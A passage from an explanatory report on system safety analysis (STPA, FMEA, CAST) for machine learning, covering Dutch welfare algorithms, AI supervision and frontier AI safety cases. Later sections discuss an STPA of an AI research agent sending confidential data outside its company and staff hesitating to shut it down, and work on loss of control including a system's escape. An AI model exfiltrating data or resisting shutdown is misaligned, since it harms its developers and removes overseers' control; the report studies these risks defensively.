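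The interview questions could have produced these gaps. Safety goals and control structures are not risks, so an official who had thought carefully about both might still leave them out when asked about risks. Someone asked about the risks of driving will probably mention ice, tiredness and drunk drivers, but few people would mention the goal of arriving alive or the structure of the traffic authorities. However, the interviews also covered ways of reducing risk, which gave officials some opportunity to mention safety goals and control structures.

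The interviewees touched on several of the missing subjects. A data scientist complained that everybody wants explainable AI but nobody has made clear what kind of explanation people require, and there were no norms for when performance or explainability was good enough. This is a complaint about undefined goals, although it concerns the quality of the system and not the harm it might do. Other remarks, taken together, come close to Rasmussen's account of drift. Another data scientist asked why anyone would criticise a system that had been working for years. A supervisor described how organisations replace experienced staff with cheaper ones once a system seems reliable, and two interviewees who used machine learning said that the government expected to spend less on processes that included it.

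The interviewees knew many of the parts but did not connect them the way the theory does, so "missed" is too strong a word for most of what they left out. Delfos and colleagues sometimes write, more cautiously, that the factors were "underemphasized or missing". Their concluding section lists only three factors as missing, not including systemic factors, which the interviewees had at least acknowledged.

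The study is also a weak test of the theory. Delfos and colleagues began with the hypothesis that systems theory best describes machine learning in government, and said that any observation that contradicted or did not support the theory would count against it. They found none, but it is hard to imagine what an interviewee could have said to contradict it. Complaints about data count as technical factors and complaints about managers count as institutional ones, and the theory covers both. When interviewees said nothing about part of the theory, the researchers concluded that the interviewees had neglected something, and did not consider that this part might matter less in a government office.

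The researchers accept part of this criticism. They used abductive reasoning, looking for a hypothesis that would explain their observations, and they concede that this cannot show that systems theory is the best or only way to look at the problem. They recommend that others try different theories. A specialist in public administration, for instance, might explain the two agencies' different readings of the citizen's data as an ordinary coordination failure, of a kind that occurred long before machine learning.

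The small sample matters less for the risk factors than for the omissions. One official who has seen an agency use a model with very low accuracy is enough to show that this happens, but twelve people are too few to show that Dutch public professionals in general overlook something. The researchers consider their sample representative, though they acknowledge that other interviewees might raise new points and that the results might differ in countries such as the United States or Singapore. The interviews also took place before the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and officials may now be more used to talking about safety requirements.

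A stronger test would be to ask each agency for its written list of accidents to prevent, the name of the person who can switch the system off, and a record of what has changed since the system went into use. An agency that could produce none of these would lack explicit goals and a control structure, even if its staff had talked about both in interviews.

### Two analyses of Dutch social security

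In 2025, researchers at Delft published two studies that apply STPA, the method of searching for unsafe control actions, to Dutch social security. Both examine how particular systems work rather than what officials think about risk.

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analysed core processes at the tax administration during the childcare benefits scandal and found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields. The simplest was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter and update fraud signals in a central database but used different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal.

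The administration's list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence also created a feedback loop. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, and while they were on it, risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people are on the list and 1,000 similar people are not, and that 5 per cent of each group have made a mistake on their forms. If caseworkers check everyone on the list but only one in ten of the others, they will find 50 mistakes among the listed people and about five among the rest. A model that learns from these results will treat listed people as ten times as risky, although both groups make mistakes at the same rate.

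The third mechanism was a misunderstanding about a checkbox labelled "1x1". Caseworkers ticked it to show that someone needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told that a tick meant proven fraud, so they treated those people as having no right to a personal payment plan. Some of these people had unknowingly filed a faulty tax return.

The checkbox and the list closely match what interviewees told Delfos and colleagues about data that changes meaning between organisations and models that reinforce their own findings. This match makes both accounts more credible as descriptions of what can happen. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds hazards, because the consultancy PwC had already described the checkbox error in a 2021 report. Enbergs and colleagues show that STPA can organise known facts usefully, but not that officials would have discovered the problems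 by using it beforehand.

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) studied two agencies that are still operating, one for unemployment insurance and one for other social insurance. Using documents and interviews, they combined STPA with actor analysis, which maps what each organisation involved wants, believes and has the power to do. Their list of losses includes people claiming benefits unjustly, people not claiming benefits they are entitled to, and people undergoing unjust or disproportionate investigations.

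The researchers left specific safety constraints out of their study to concentrate on losses and hazards, but they add that such constraints were hard to define for this type of system and on such a broad scale. This makes it easier to excuse officials in the earlier interviews who did not mention constraints. Everyone in air traffic control agrees that two aircraft should not collide, but people disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may investigate to catch one dishonest one. Stricter checks reduce unjust claims but increase unjust investigations. An official may say nothing about constraints because politicians have not decided what the limit is.

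Their three hazards are also less exact than the theory requires. Two of them, the use of flawed logic and the use of flawed information in algorithmic systems, look more like causes of a hazard under Leveson's definition. A hazard would be, for example, an agency paying somebody less than the law prescribes. If three researchers trained in the method struggle to keep causes and hazards apart across a whole sector, a busy agency is unlikely to learn to do it from a checklist. The method is easier to apply to a single system, where Delfos and colleagues also expect it to be most useful. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* is a case study of a single model, which a major Dutch city once used to help its officials detect fraud. It identifies five types of hazard that could have followed from the model's introduction.

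Segeren and colleagues did find parts of a control structure at the two agencies. The agencies dealt with outside auditors, an ethics committee and panels of citizens. One had a group in which managers discussed the algorithms and related policies, and the other held workshops where employees from different divisions could raise problems. Delfos and colleagues do not name the organisations they studied, so these two may or may not be among them. But the example shows that an agency can have controls that its staff might not think to mention when asked about risks.

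The evidence on drift is mixed. In the early 2010s Dutch politicians emphasised efficiency and action against fraud, and this emphasis helped bring about the childcare benefits scandal. By the early 2020s the emphasis had shifted to care and service to citizens. Segeren and colleagues now see efficiency returning, with AI as the proposed answer to staff shortages. Rasmussen described this pressure towards efficiency, but in this case priorities have swung back and forth instead of drifting steadily, so a scandal can evidently reverse the drift for a while.

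These studies are not independent of one another, because Dobbe co-authored both of them and the study by Delfos and colleagues. Dobbe had earlier made the general case for applying system safety to AI and, according to TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, also helped create the Dutch algorithm watchdog and the public register of algorithms. Segeren did the research as an intern at the watchdog and later took a job there. Their positions gave them access and detailed knowledge, but nobody outside this group seems to have checked whether another method would have found the same problems.

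### Dutch algorithm supervision since 2024

The watchdog is part of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. Delfos and colleagues used it as an example of an unfinished control structure, because parliament had given the AP the new role without extending its legal mandate. Several other bodies were publishing reports on government algorithms, and it was unclear how they divided the work. Segeren and colleagues likewise found that the coordinating supervisor had no formal powers of its own and had to rely on informal contacts and the powers of other supervisors, which put the action condition in doubt. Observability was also in doubt. The supervisor could not count on knowing which algorithms were in use, because the law did not oblige agencies to enter them in the public register.

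However, the AP could already intervene under EU privacy law when an organisation processed personal data for an algorithm unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency, and many algorithms in social security depend on personal data.

The AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, leaves most supervision to member states. In a letter to parliament on 20 April, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), the Dutch ministry of economic affairs and climate, described the cabinet's plan to divide this work among ten authorities. Existing inspectorates would supervise AI in the products and sectors they already know, such as medical devices and finance. The AP would supervise banned practices, transparency requirements and a large part of the high-risk uses. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would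 together coordinate the ten authorities.

This would answer part of the criticism by Delfos and colleagues, since each area would have a named supervisor with legal powers. But those powers depend on a Dutch implementing act, which the cabinet expected to take effect after the EU deadline. Until then, organisations must meet the obligations that already apply, while the ten authorities have no formal task or powers under the AI Act to enforce them.

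Members of parliament quickly noticed the danger of overlap. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions about the plan, five parties asked about the delay, the division of work and the money. The Christian Democrats wanted to know how the cabinet would prevent gaps and overlaps where AI, fundamental rights and product safety meet. JA21 asked which authority would take the lead when several had powers over the same system, and what the AP and the RDI could do to enforce coordination. The supervisor worried about people who each assume that somebody else is paying attention, and these questions express a similar worry about the supervisors themselves.

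A lack of money could limit the plan as much as the law does. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million (about 5 per cent) less than in 2026. That budget covers all the AP's work, so the cut need not fall on the supervision of algorithms, but unless the government adds money, the AP will have to take on new tasks with a smaller budget. On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) noted in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.*, a motion they tabled with a third member, that no money had been set aside for this supervision from 2028. They asked the government to work out what the supervisors need and to report back before the spring budget of 2027.

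*AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP has told certain organisations to start preparing for an assessment that becomes compulsory in December 2027 and must be done before they use a high-risk AI system. An agency can use the assessment to write down which harms its system must not cause, the explicit goal that Delfos and colleagues found missing. It could also become another form that people fill in without thinking. Much will depend on what happens after the system goes into use. If an agency later replaces its experienced caseworkers with cheaper staff, somebody has to recognise that the original assessment no longer holds and have the authority to reopen it.

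## Methods for finding missing controls in machine learning systems

An official who must assess a high-risk system before it goes into use needs a better method than listing whatever dangers come to mind. Engineers call the search for such dangers hazard analysis. Company practitioners assessed two methods for it, FMEA and STPA, after five-minute introductions. FMEA starts from the parts of a system, while STPA starts from the losses that people want to prevent.

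### Scoring failures with FMEA

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a paper on vehicle safety, describes Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method, because analysts begin with the components. They write down each component or step, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. In the usual scored version, they then rate every failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection score of 10 means that people are very unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. The product of the three scores ranks the failures:

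risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Take the invented city office that uses a risk score to choose which housing benefit claims its investigators examine. A team there might score four failures like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing income data | Some claims arrive without an income | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
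| Writing to the claimant | The letter goes to an old address | 6 | 3 | 7 | 126 |
| Entering evidence | The investigator opens the wrong file | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Scoring claims | The model does not run overnight | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The office would start with the income data. If it added a check that rejects claims with an empty income field, the detection score might fall from 6 to 2 and the product from 168 to 56. The misdirected letters would then top the list.

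A severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4, so multiplying the scores can rank failures in an odd order. Here the misdirected letter ranks above the entry in the wrong file, although the team considers the wrong entry more harmful. Many teams therefore review every very severe failure, regardless of the product of its scores.

FMEA also works best when the parts of a system have little effect on one another. The *STPA Handbook* gives a counterexample from Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. Although no part of any car had failed, the rental cars could not drive off when the ferries arrived, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks came.

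Something similar can happen in the benefits office if an investigator enters the score itself as evidence, the software accepts any text, and the finance department leaves the correction for its next quarterly batch. The investigator and the finance department are following their instructions, and the software is working as specified. A thoughtful team might still add "investigator misreads the score" to its table, but FMEA gives it no particular reason to look at the finance department's timetable.

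### STPA in four steps

Analysts are more likely to find that timetable with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose the office has several weaknesses. Its investigators have a target for recovered money and see each file only as it stood on the night the model ran. Only the finance department can restart payments, and it does so once a quarter. The legal department holds hearings for claimants but does not pass on the results. The head of investigations rechecks a sample of stopped payments every month and can take the model out of use.

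Analysts begin with losses and hazards. Two losses are enough here:

- L1: a household with a right to the benefit loses its home.
- L2: the city pays benefit to people who have no right to it.

Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: the office withholds a payment with no sound evidence of fraud beyond the score (L1).
- H2: the office continues to withhold a payment after the claimant has proved entitlement (L1).
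- H3: the office continues to pay a claim despite sound evidence of fraud (L2).

The *STPA Handbook* recommends that each hazard name the system, the condition to prevent and the losses that may follow. It advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analysis is meant to work out what "unsafe" means. "The investigator misreads the score" would be a cause, not a hazard, and a team that started with it might never look for other reasons why an honest household goes unpaid.

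Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. The constraint from H2 is that the office must restart a payment once the claimant has proved entitlement, but it doesn't set a deadline. The handbook's constraint on aircraft braking also leaves the time open, as "within TBD seconds" of landing, where TBD means "to be determined". Writing "within TBD days" for the benefits office makes it clear that someone still has to decide how long an honest household can wait.

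The next step is to draw the office's safety control structure, with arrows for commands and feedback. In table form, it looks like this:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Head of investigations | Sets targets and instructions, withdraws the model | Money recovered, monthly sample of stopped payments |
| Legal department | Overturns a decision after a hearing | Appeals from claimants |
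| Investigator | Stops a payment by entering evidence | Risk score, file as it stood when the model ran |
| Finance department | Restarts a payment | Requests from investigators, read once a quarter |

Analysts identify missing feedback by working backwards from each responsibility. They ask what the controller must know to carry it out, and then what information would supply that knowledge. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it can do using the speed of the wheels. Similarly, the head of investigations must withdraw the model if it leads to too many wrong decisions, so she has to know how many were wrong. The results of the hearings would help her find out, but she does not receive them.

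An arrow in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the report is accurate. The third step is to ask how each command could do harm. A control action can be unsafe because a controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or continues it too long or too briefly. Each entry in the following table describes the circumstances in which the action, or its absence, would create a hazard.

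| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator stops a payment | The file contains sound evidence of fraud (H3) | The only evidence is the score (H1) | The claimant's documents have not reached the file yet (H1) | The stop continues after the claimant has proved entitlement (H2) |
| Finance department restarts a payment | The claimant has proved entitlement (H2) | The evidence of fraud still stands (H3) | The restart waits for the quarterly batch (H2) | Does not apply |
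| Head of investigations withdraws the model | Many of the resulting stops are wrong (H1) | The model works well and investigators have no other way to choose files (H3) | The withdrawal comes after months of wrong stops (H1) | The model returns before anyone has corrected it (H1) |

The circumstances are essential because stopping a payment is not always unsafe. If it were, nobody would have given investigators the power to do it. The table also gives the analysis a clear end point. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, engineers who used STPA on the American missile defence system valued knowing that they had finished once they had examined every control action.

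The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. For example, an investigator might stop a payment based on the score alone if she overestimates how many flagged claimants are fraudsters, or if she has a target to meet.

Analysts also have to ask why a correct decision might have no effect. Here a request to restart a payment can wait up to three months without anyone breaking a rule, because the finance department has no deadline.

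The monthly recheck is also weak. Suppose investigators stop ten payments a month, two of them wrongly, and the head of investigations rechecks two of the ten. Her sample will miss both mistakes about 62 per cent of the time (8/10 × 7/9). Even when she picks a wrongly stopped payment, she reads the same out-of-date file as the investigator and may reach the same conclusion.

The analyst can use these scenarios to list the controls the office needs, and check who is responsible for each and what that person can find out. Because the office and its weaknesses are invented, the result illustrates the procedure but does not show how many gaps it would uncover in a real office.

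| Control the office needs | Owner | Feedback to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Define "sound evidence" | None | None |
| Stop payments only on sound evidence | Investigator | Lacks documents that arrived after the model ran |
| Restart wrongly stopped payments by a deadline | None (the finance department pays, but nobody answers for delays) | None (nobody records how long households wait) |
| Withdraw the model if it leads to many wrong stops | Head of investigations | Lacks the results of hearings |
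| Overturn wrong decisions | Legal department | Covers only households that appeal |
| Review the score threshold when claims or staffing change | None | None |

### Gap analysis of an existing organisation

When an organisation already has a control structure, analysts can begin with a gap analysis, which matches every safety requirement to the people who are supposed to enforce it. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a gap analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority, which the agency set up after the loss of *Columbia* and modelled partly on the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The chief engineer delegated approval of technical decisions to "warrant holders". A group at MIT compared the written plans with the safety requirements.

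The group found that engineers were supposed to raise concerns through the warrant holders but had no defined way to raise a concern about a warrant holder. The plans also made nobody responsible for ensuring that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Other responsibilities overlapped. The new authority and an existing headquarters office both set technical standards, and the plans didn't clearly divide the work, so each might leave a standard to the other or the two might issue conflicting ones.

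NASA had documented its plans in detail, which made the comparison easier. Most organisations have job descriptions but do not list safety duties separately, so an analyst may have to interview staff to find out who does what.

The MIT group then used STPA to identify about 250 risks in the new arrangement. NASA's own experts, working separately through interviews and meetings, identified about 100, all of which were also on the MIT list. These counts exaggerate the difference between the two results, because many of the MIT group's risks were closely related. A small part of the difference also arose because the MIT group included Congress and the White House in its analysis. Nobody can tell whether NASA's experts overlooked the other risks or considered them and left them out.

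A gap analysis can also find nothing missing when control is poor. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug over a suspected link to heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, associated Vioxx with more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths. A later gap analysis of American drug safety found no obvious missing responsibility, because the FDA, the manufacturers and the doctors were all supposed to watch for harmful effects.

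An analyst has to ask whether each control's owner has the information, the resources and a sufficient reason to act. Merck earned $2.5 billion from Vioxx in 2003, about 11 per cent of its revenue, and never carried out the follow-up safety studies that the FDA had recommended. Doctors depended heavily on the company for information about the drug. In the benefits office, the investigator is responsible for stopping payments only on sound evidence, but she also has a target that rewards her for stopping more of them.

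### CAST for investigating accidents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes CAST (Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory) as the "sister-process" of STPA. After an accident, investigators using CAST draw the same kind of control structure as in STPA, but they start from the loss and ask why the controls did not prevent it. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

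If a household in the example lost its home, analysts using CAST would ask what the investigator, the finance department and the head of investigations each knew at the time, and why their decisions had seemed reasonable. An office that had already carried out an STPA could save them time by sharing its diagram and table of unsafe control actions. They could also check whether the STPA analysts had foreseen the sequence of events, and then ask either why nobody acted on the warning or why the analysis missed it.

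### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether the four steps work for machine learning. They applied STPA to three systems and wrote up the lessons as a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. The systems differed in how much they left to people, and the researchers put very different amounts of effort into learning about them:

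- A Dutch early-warning system uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict sepsis in premature babies. A clinician makes the final decision. The lead author met the developer and data scientist once and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper.
- A Canadian system for people with diabetes uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to set insulin doses without a person's approval. The lead author held monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months.
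- Text-to-image models help artists make storyboards for videos. The lead author interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen.

The team drew nine control diagrams, three for each system. The first step needed the most change and the third needed the least. The losses included a baby's death, a patient's injury, a patient's loss of privacy and an artist's loss of creativity. The researchers drew the boundaries around activities such as collecting data and developing the model, because developers have more control over these activities than over what a model learns.

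They also found that a machine learning component's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis alert gives information to a clinician, who may ignore it. If the hospital requires clinicians to act on the alert, it becomes a controller because it constrains their decisions. In the benefits office, the risk score would become a controller if investigators had to stop every payment with a score above the threshold.

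Even if the sepsis model performs acceptably by itself, a clinician who trusts a wrong alert too much could misdiagnose a baby, a hazard that an accuracy test could miss. The analysis of the image models showed that a "responsible AI" analyst set safety requirements for the training data but received no report from the data scientists who had to meet them. The analyst might also have no time to review the data before launch.

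The researchers thought one type of loss scenario was unique to AI. A model's abilities may outgrow its safeguards when developers retrain it or people use it for new purposes. Delfos and colleagues described the opposite danger in Dutch agencies, where the code stays the same while the organisation around it changes.

In earlier work on image models, the researchers compared STPA with FMEA and concluded that STPA gave a more structured search and took better account of how a company organises development. They also argue that auditing only the sepsis system's model would not have revealed the hazard. This is plausible, but they cite no such audit.

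PHASE sometimes lists causes as hazards, as Segeren and colleagues do in their study of Dutch social security. The worked example in PHASE concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its hazards include "The judge misuses the system" and the developers' failure to understand the model. The hazard would be better stated as a court keeping somebody in prison because of a wrong prediction.

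### Language models as assistants

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to reduce the labour by having a language model do much of the listing. They analysed an app that recommends hiking trails inside ChatGPT. They chose the app because it looked harmless and had hardly any controls beyond its instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

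Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers listed 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that maintain the trails. They found 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards for these groups, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of the results without a systematic search, such as the app sending people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions.

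The later steps produced a more practical finding. The researchers applied STPA's checklist to a dashboard they had designed for monitoring the app, and noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly or keep taking its alerts seriously after many false ones. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person to check every month that the operator was doing the job. The problem is a realistic one to look for, since Uber had cameras in its test cars but seldom watched the recordings.

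The two-dollar cost does not include people's time. If a developer spent two minutes on each of the 1,159 hazards, reading them would take almost 39 hours. Merging them makes the list manageable, but someone still has to check that no important hazard has been lost by merging it into a vaguer one. Hong and colleagues took only three of their 50 hazards through to the design of controls. Some of the 50 would not count as hazards under stricter rules. For instance, "lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution.

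Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model and produce a shallow analysis. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably make better suggestions, but any model would still need to be told, or given records showing, that a finance department processes corrections once a quarter. For the insulin study, for example, the lead author consulted two researchers as well as published sources. Using an OpenAI model to analyse an app built on another OpenAI product may also be a problem, because the two could share blind spots.

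Mylius is more optimistic about automation. STPA breaks the work into small tasks and records how each result follows from an earlier one, so a person can check a model's contribution more easily than with an unstructured list. Mylius also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should be considered experimental until research proves it valid.

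### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius reviewed the safety policies of companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some policies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

To show what such a method could add, Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that carries out research tasks inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mylius concentrated on one of six losses, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. He then examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

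Some of the causes were technical, but others resembled the gaps in the benefits office. The staff responsible for shutting down the agent might hesitate because managers wanted the research finished, and might lack the authority to insist. One safeguard had no feedback, so nobody could confirm that it had worked. According to Mylius, a safety case that addressed such causes would give more assurance. The comparison between methods is not a fair one, because the sketch was not meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have led to similar results.

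STPA can also structure a safety case. The main claim, that the system is safe to deploy, depends on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those depend on claims about hazards, which in turn depend on claims about control actions and how they could go wrong. Evidence that particular safeguards are in place supports the claims at the lowest level. If the company later changes a safeguard, it can see which claims to recheck.

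Mylius carried out the analysis during a research fellowship in 2025. To indicate what a company might spend, the paper cites a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in Google's services. The engineers estimated that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little work for the benefit if the estimate is right, but they made it in hindsight, and the trial was about keeping services running. Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own trials and record the cost and the new hazards they find.

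Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the same theory to clarify the term "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Some writers use the term for a powerful system's sudden escape, and others for a society's slow slide into dependence on AI. Writers also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm (a "loss" in Leveson's terms) or a condition that may lead to one (a "hazard").

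Barrett and colleagues go through the parts of a simple control loop instead of choosing one definition. The parts are the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, its means of acting, its sensors and the process itself. For each part, they provide prompts about how AI could make control inadequate. They also describe how small deteriorations in several parts can add up until control is lost, which resembles Rasmussen's idea of drift. They demonstrate the prompts on one case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

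The five researchers produced a checklist and a common vocabulary more than a set of newly discovered hazards. Their work covers only the operation of a system, not its development, and only one simple type of control loop. It excludes systems with several AI agents and systems that modify their own training. The prompts also do not help anyone decide whether to build a more capable model, and Barrett and colleagues say there can be no evidence yet that the prompts would work for systems more intelligent than people.

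### Does a longer list make a system safer?

The *STPA Handbook* reports that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and that in all of them analysts using STPA found every cause the older methods had found and many others, with much less time and money. These are strong claims from the people who developed the method.

Other researchers' conclusions are more mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a 2024 paper on autonomous ships, summarises several comparisons. Two studies of such ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots found STPA superior to another method but still recommended using both. Researchers who applied STPA, FMEA and two other methods to automatic car brakes found that each had advantages and disadvantages.

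Most such comparisons count or classify the hazards on each list. Finding extra hazards is useful only if they could happen and someone acts on them. A team with 250 risks on its list may be more likely to overlook the important one than a team with 100.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) project. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and they learned only afterwards what had gone wrong with these systems in service.

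This is the best evidence so far that STPA can help people find important dangers, but the conclusions come from surveys and evaluations by the participants, their projects were small, and Thomas is one of the handbook's two authors. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but the causes of the crashes were already well known.

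Nobody seems to have run a similar test on a machine learning system, but *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) suggests how one might work. At a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, the researchers compared the results of a healthcare version of FMEA with those of a structured "what if" discussion, and compared both with risks identified from past events. A benefits office could have two teams list the risks in its system before launch, then compare their lists a year later with the problems raised at hearings.

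Such a test would also show how much the results depend on the analysts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect what they include, and recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a 2026 study of a radiotherapy system, for example, the team prioritized scenarios that interested the hospital department, often because of recent experiences there, and warned that the results would not carry over to other departments. The team also listed the time that STPA may take as a limitation, although the handbook says STPA lowers costs.

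Thomas and Van Houdt say an STPA team needs an expert facilitator, typically someone with years of practice on large projects. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a trial within a few weeks. Both may be right, since learning the steps is easier than noticing what a team has left out. But a city office with one data scientist is unlikely to have either kind of person, and its managers may not realise that their analysis is poor.

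Even good analysts cannot settle what counts as harm or, as in Dutch social security, how to balance protecting honest claimants against pursuing fraud. STPA does not give the probability of each hazard or a way to weigh hazards against each other. Rismani and colleagues argue that listing the losses first at least lets people see and challenge omissions, but this helps only if the people who could challenge them are shown the list.

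## The dispute over whether safety can be built into the model

An STPA of a machine learning system covers the people and organisations around the model. Many AI researchers concentrate on the model itself, training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it for dangerous abilities and trying to correct what the tests reveal. Between 2022 and 2026, specialists in system safety questioned how much this work can achieve. Most people on both sides accept that safety depends partly on the model. They disagree about whether anyone can call a model safe before knowing how people will use it, and about who has to deal with the remaining danger.

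### Dobbe's lessons for AI

In 2022 Dobbe applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Researchers had proposed ways to measure and remove bias in such models' output. But officers still decide whom to arrest, so correcting the model does not break the feedback loop between patrols and crime records that Delfos described.

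Accidents also involve the whole system. In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot feature failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay attentive, but federal investigators found that the design let them stop paying attention for long periods and that the car could not identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either make the vision system detect such lorries or allow the feature only where its errors cannot create a hazard. Restricting the feature could protect drivers while engineers were still improving the model.

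Dobbe also objects to treating safety as a low probability of failure. Developers usually train a model to optimise a single score, which lumps many dangerous situations together without anyone having to describe them. Training makes bad outputs rarer but cannot rule them out. He wants engineers to assume that the model will fail and to check whether the safeguards around it work.

### His reply to the International AI Safety Report

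In January 2025, 96 experts chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The report recognises the need for system safety, but most of the remedies it reviews are technical, and its executive summary leaves system safety out.

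Dobbe (2025) replied a week later, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, that the experts had mistaken reliability for safety. Their glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or content filter. These definitions leave out users, as well as remedies such as training users or banning certain uses. Dobbe argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe, since accurate facial recognition can help someone persecute a minority. An unreliable system can also be safe. Dobbe's example is a weather model, which can be wrong without endangering aircraft because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

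Dobbe also applies the "curse of flexibility", a problem that Leveson described in ordinary software. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they often add more code instead of redesigning the system. They are limited by how much people can understand. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case, because companies want them to serve almost any purpose and nobody understands well how they work inside. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that for many safety-critical tasks a simpler model or some other solution makes more sense.

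That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If safety belongs to the whole system, a general-purpose model is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. A hospital might use one safely for a narrow task with good checks, just as pilots can use an imperfect weather forecast. The argument does support the weaker claim that nobody can certify such a model as safe for every use.

### Six unlearned lessons

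Kroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions from past disasters. They describe six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, and give symptoms of each failure in AI companies.

| Unlearned lesson | Earlier case | Symptom in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety, and risk as a property of the model |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
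| Permanent rush cultures | Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and release unfinished products as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms or send the findings through lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models in place of governing the system |
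| Kick the can | Uber's test-car crash | Companies put a "human in the loop" and so shift liability to users or contractors |

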